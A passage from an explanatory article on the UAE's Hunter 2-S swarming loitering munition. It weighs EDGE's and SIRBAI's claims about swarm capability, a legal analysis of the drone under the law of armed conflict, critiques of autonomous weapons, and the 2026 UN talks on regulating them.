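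EDGE executives also told Monocle that the armed forces had used Shadow loitering munitions extensively to help intercept Iranian attacks. None of these reports mentions Hunter. In an August AFP report republished by Al-Monitor, Khaled Al Zaabi, who heads EDGE's platforms and systems division, said that "a lot of products are now battle proven" but did not list them.

The company's wartime claims need some caution. EDGE said that its own systems had eliminated more than 85 per cent of the Iranian drones, according to The National's *More than 85% of Iran's drone strikes on UAE thwarted by Edge* (2026). But Al Marar told Breaking Defense that the figure of 80 to 85 per cent covered all locally developed systems, "not necessarily EDGE". Albert Vidal, a researcher at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, said in the AFP report that such figures were hard to verify independently.

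Hunter's absence from these reports is weak evidence about whether it works. The UAE was mostly defending itself against drones and missiles, while Halcon designed the 2-S to attack ground targets. With a range of 50 km, it could not have reached most targets in Iran from the UAE.

Tawazun ordered both the Hunter 2-S and Shadow families at the same fair in 2023, and the Shadow order was worth AED 1.33 billion. Since then, Shadow has gained an export customer and has reportedly been used in war, and journalists visiting EDGE in 2026 saw Shadows being assembled and flown. There is no comparable public evidence for the Hunter 2-S.

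### SIRBAI and the region's "first" drone swarm

On 20 January 2026, almost four years after EDGE unveiled its swarming drones, another Abu Dhabi company, SIRBAI, used the same exhibition to present what it called "the Middle East's first AI-powered autonomous drone swarm technology" (company statement on Zawya: *SIRBAI launches Middle East's first AI-powered autonomous drone swarm technology*, 2026). SIRBAI sells software that runs on other manufacturers' drones. It said the software combines mission planning with "distributed decision-making" and keeps a swarm coordinated when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The work builds partly on research at the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. NextGen Defense illustrated the launch with a company picture of three drones in formation.

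Two days later, EDGE signed a partnership with SIRBAI. In their announcement, which EDR Magazine published as *SIRBAI Partners with EDGE to advance AI-Powered swarming capabilities* (2026), the companies said EDGE had evaluated the software in a series of demonstrations and confirmed its "operational readiness". They did not disclose which drones they used or how many flew. They described the agreement both as a plan to "explore" using the software and as a commitment to integrate it across EDGE's drones, from small portable models to large combat aircraft. Al Hammadi's Gulf News article, *SIRBAI, EDGE team up to boost AI-powered drone swarm capabilities* (2026), reports the same terms, and neither article mentions Hunter.

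Taken literally, SIRBAI's claim to be first would mean that the Hunter 2-S did not yet have a working AI swarm capability. But SIRBAI had a commercial reason to call itself first and did not explain how it had ruled out earlier systems. It may also have meant something narrower, such as the first swarm software in the region that works on many kinds of drone. In that case both claims could be true, because EDGE had promoted swarming as a feature of one model.

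EDGE's decision to sign is better evidence than SIRBAI's slogan, because EDGE knows how well its own software works. Two months earlier, Besri had told Valpolini that EDGE wanted to own as much of its technology as possible, though it would still outsource where that made sense, and that he considered software and algorithms among the "disruptive elements". If Halcon had built swarm software that was easy to extend to EDGE's other drones, EDGE would have had less reason to look outside. The partnership therefore suggests that EDGE did not consider Hunter's software sufficient for its whole range. That software could still coordinate a group of Hunter 2-S drones, since a program written for one small aircraft may be hard to adapt to others.

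## How does Hunter figure in the argument over autonomous swarms?

Most of the argument over autonomous weapons concerns whole classes of weapon rather than particular products. The Lieber Institute's analysis of March 2022 is an exception. In it, Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, applied the law of armed conflict to the Hunter 2-S about five weeks after EDGE unveiled it. He concluded that the drone was probably lawful and that the ethical case for it was "strong", but noted that he was relying on the limited information then available to the public. Later information casts doubt on some of his assumptions, which weakens some of his conclusions but not others.

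### Nasu's analysis

The law treats a weapon and its use separately. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for example, nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if its design causes needless suffering. Nasu thought the 2-S would pass the first test as long as it was accurate and reliable enough. He thought the second did not apply because it protects people, and he took the 2-S to be an anti-materiel weapon, meant for destroying objects such as aircraft and armoured vehicles. He also saw no sign that it would carry anything states have agreed to ban, such as chemical weapons.

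Most of the analysis is about how the drones are used. Nasu wrote that commanders have to make sure the drones operate within the law, though the drones do not have to understand it. One duty is to attack only military targets, and image recognition is of limited help because an object's status can depend on what people are doing with it. A civilian vehicle becomes a lawful target if someone is using it to carry a bomb to a checkpoint, but it looks the same as before. Nasu thought armed forces could avoid this problem if a person selected the target and the drones used image recognition only to find and confirm it.

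Military planners call the choice of weapons for a given target "weaponeering". They consider how large and hard the target is, how likely a weapon is to damage it, and at what speed and angle the weapon should arrive. In a 2-S swarm, the drones would do part of this work during the attack by allocating targets. Nasu did not think that giving this work to software was unlawful in itself.

Nasu distinguishes human error from errors by the image-recognition software. If analysts supply the wrong coordinates and the drones correctly follow the description they were given to a civilian building, he argues that delegating the task to software does not make the attack indiscriminate, because the error was human. But he considers an attack indiscriminate if commanders used the drones knowing that the risk of misidentification was intolerable, or in surroundings where they knew the software got objects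 wrong.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions, including verifying the target. The drones' cameras could help with this when no other reconnaissance is available. But Nasu asked whether a drone would break off its attack if the image did not match the operator's chosen target, the target was no longer lawful, or civilians appeared nearby. Crews can sometimes "shift cold", or steer a laser-guided bomb away from its target after release, but the bomb still lands somewhere. A loitering drone could go back to circling. The law does not forbid weapons that cannot abort when aborting is not feasible, but Nasu thought armed forces may need to consider an abort function if the technology allows it.

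The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Critics of autonomous weapons often object that software cannot make this judgement. Nasu answered that the question arises only where civilians may be present, and that commanders could restrict the swarm to battlefields where they expect none.

His ethical case rests on accuracy. If the swarm sends the right number of drones and they hit their targets, an army uses fewer munitions and harms fewer bystanders. He thought the case would be stronger if the drones could also catch human errors, for instance by aborting when they found something unexpected at the coordinates. He added that the 2-S was partly shielded from the usual criticism of autonomous weapons because it attacked objects and had only limited autonomy.

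### Three doubtful premises

The first premise is that the 2-S is a weapon against objects only. Army Technology says it can be used against "soft targets" as well as light and armoured vehicles. Soft targets are unprotected, which could mean radars or lorries but also people in the open. Halcon's brochure of October 2022, which appeared after Nasu wrote, describes a fragmentation warhead, which scatters metal splinters and works well against people. Attacking an occupied vehicle also endangers its crew, even if the vehicle is the official target.

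If armed forces use the drone against people, the rule on needless suffering does apply. The 2-S would probably still comply, since armies have long used fragmentation weapons lawfully. Choosing targets lawfully would become much harder, because a person or a machine would have to tell fighters from civilians and recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects. Al Mansoori's criteria of size, shape and category might separate a tank from a car, but they are of little use for these judgements. Nasu's conclusion about the weapon itself would still hold, but the drone would be more open to ethical objections.

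Nasu also assumed that the 2-S was a "kinetic-kill vehicle", a term that normally means a weapon that destroys its target by hitting it, without an explosive. But Shephard reported a 2 kg warhead later that year, and the drone's low kinetic energy also makes the assumption unlikely. An 8 kg drone flying at 80 km/h has about 2 kilojoules of kinetic energy, similar to a rifle bullet. Doubling its speed in a dive would give it 8 kilojoules, while one kilogram of TNT releases about 4,200. Nasu mentioned "high-temperature effects", so he may have meant a shaped charge, which uses an explosive to drive a jet of metal through armour.

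His general point about proportionality does not depend on the warhead, because where there are no civilians, there is no civilian harm to weigh. But he also suggested that the drone's design would limit how far fragments travel, and a fragmentation warhead makes that less likely. Commanders would therefore have to rely more on keeping the drones away from civilians.

The warhead also makes target allocation more important than Nasu's analysis implies. Al Mansoori's two to five drones would carry between 4 and 10 kg of warheads, so a commander who approves the attack before the swarm sets the number of drones cannot properly judge the possible harm. One solution would be to judge every attack by the largest number the swarm could send. Another would be to cap the number, but EDGE has not said whether the system allows this.

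The third premise, that a person selects the target, is the most important. EDGE's product page supports it, but the company's accounts conflict on who starts an attack. Nasu himself expected drones like the 2-S to be useful with "limited human intervention", especially where an enemy disrupts communications. This is in tension with the premise, because a pilot who has lost contact with the drones cannot designate a target. The premise could still hold if a person chose the target before launch, but the drones would then have to recognise it on their own and notice if circumstances had changed.

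The 2-S would not automatically be unlawful if no person selected the target. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, and the test of whether a weapon is accurate enough would stay the same. But Nasu's way around the limits of image recognition would no longer work, because the software would have to judge whether an object was a military target, and a commander would need to know how often it was wrong in similar surroundings. Halcon has not published any such figures. The lack of figures also affects the ethical case, even if all three premises hold, because Nasu inferred the drone's accuracy from what it was designed to do, and no swarm test results are public.

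### The case against autonomous swarms

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has since 2021 urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It wants limits on all others, such as using them only against objects that are military by nature, only in places without civilians, and with a person able to intervene. It renewed its call for "meaningful human control" in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November.

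Nasu thought the 2-S would be easiest to defend under similar limits, with an object as the target, no civilians on the battlefield and a way to abort. He left these conditions largely to commanders applying existing law, whereas the ICRC wants new rules to make them binding, so that a commander under pressure could not drop them.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) objects to machines making life-and-death decisions. It reports that most supporters of a treaty want roughly the two bans that the ICRC proposes, plus rules to keep people in control of all other autonomous weapons. The report does not mention Hunter, but it defines an autonomous weapon by who or what selects the target. A 2-S whose pilot designates every target is therefore not one, even if the drones then divide the work among themselves. A 2-S that picks its own targets would be one, and the proposed ban would cover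 it if it operated without meaningful human control.

However, a pilot's approval may not be enough for meaningful control. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study loitering munitions in general, argue that automated features have already reduced the control and judgement that operators exercise over individual attacks. The concern applies to the 2-S, whose pilot would depend on the drones to find a target and send back images of it. If the software had already labelled an object as a tank, a hurried pilot might agree without checking. A defender of the drone could reply that artillery crews often cannot see their targets, so a pilot with live video may exercise better judgement than they do.

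Evidence for either view is hard to find. Watts and Bode, in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, caution that public information on autonomy in these weapons can be vague or contradictory. They add that a weapon may have automated features that no armed force has fielded, and that outsiders do not know the rules under which soldiers operate it. Even a complete technical description of Hunter would therefore not show how much control a pilot has in practice.

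Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, makes the more sweeping argument that large, armed and fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, because they could kill on a large scale and nobody would control whom they hit. He first made the argument in 2020, before the 2-S existed. It depends on size and full autonomy, and Hunter's maker has not claimed a swarm that is large or autonomous enough to qualify. A full launcher of 64 drones carries 128 kg of warheads, a little over half the weight of a 500-pound bomb. Drones that each find a separate victim could kill more people than one bomb of the same weight, but 64 of them would still fall far short of the mass casualties that concern Kallenborn. His argument would become more relevant if an army combined many launchers and removed the pilot.

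Nasu's ethical case rests on greater accuracy, but the value of that accuracy is disputed. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, accepts that more sophisticated autonomous weapons may eventually comply better with the law. But it warns that weapons better at distinguishing between people would also be better tools for targeted killing and genocide. This objection is weaker against the 2-S as Al Mansoori described it, because the drone sorts vehicles by size and shape, which does not identify individuals or ethnic groups. The objection would apply if Halcon gave the drones software for recognising people.

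Responsibility is also disputed. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, sets out the objection that someone must answer for civilian deaths, and that autonomy makes it hard to identify who. Suppose a pilot approves an attack on a lorry and the swarm sends five drones where two would have been enough, killing people nearby. The pilot chose the lorry but not the amount of force, and the programmer knew nothing of the place. Nasu would answer that the commander is responsible for using the swarm only where it can operate lawfully. That gives a court someone to hold to account, but fault would be hard to prove if the commander could not have foreseen how many drones the swarm would send.

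Al Qubaisi also lists the arguments for autonomous weapons. Such weapons do not tire or panic, can go where soldiers would be at risk, and can keep operating when the enemy cuts communications. This last advantage is hard to combine with human approval. A 2-S that stops attacking when it loses contact with its pilot is easier to defend ethically, but an enemy can defeat it more easily by jamming.

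### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026, 76 states were willing to negotiate from that draft, and 130 had expressed general support for a binding agreement, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The expert talks ended that month with nearly 130 countries agreeing on a text that defined the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

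The CCW's review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations. After a week of talks that ended early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

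Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed overnight. At about 2:00 the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. The talks were closed and Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so his account of who objected to what is partisan and partly second-hand. But the ABC News report confirms the main result, that states did not commit to binding rules.

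Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points out a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol, and a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of parties, 65 or more, agree. Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that support negotiating on the draft, 70 of which are parties to the convention. Some of them may want to negotiate only if Russia and the United States take part, so the count does not guarantee a majority for this route. For now, the existing law that Nasu applied still governs Hunter's use, and there is no new rule on how much of an attack a swarm may decide.

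### The UAE's position

At UMEX in 2022, Mohammed Al Bawardi, the UAE's minister of state for defence affairs, called for human oversight of AI and for tight regulation, according to The National. In the same speech he praised unmanned systems because they "don't become tired". He was discussing both civilian and military drones, and the newspaper does not report him explaining what oversight would mean for a weapon. A person who approves each attack would provide oversight, and one who supervises a swarm and can call it back might too. Al Mansoori called the drones' "level of autonomy" a "significant achievement".

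The UAE was one of 11 countries that abstained in December 2023 on the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 countries supported. A year later it voted for a second resolution, which passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to the record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Of the other ten countries that abstained in 2023, only Madagascar and Niger also switched to yes. China, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained again.

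The voting record does not include reasons, and a yes vote is weak evidence that a government wants a treaty. The United States also voted for the 2024 resolution, and two years later campaigners were accusing it of blocking binding rules. The UAE has not been prominent in the expert talks either, and Automated Decision Research does not name it among the countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session. Its public record is therefore consistent with either support for binding rules or a preference for voluntary ones that would leave EDGE free to develop Hunter.
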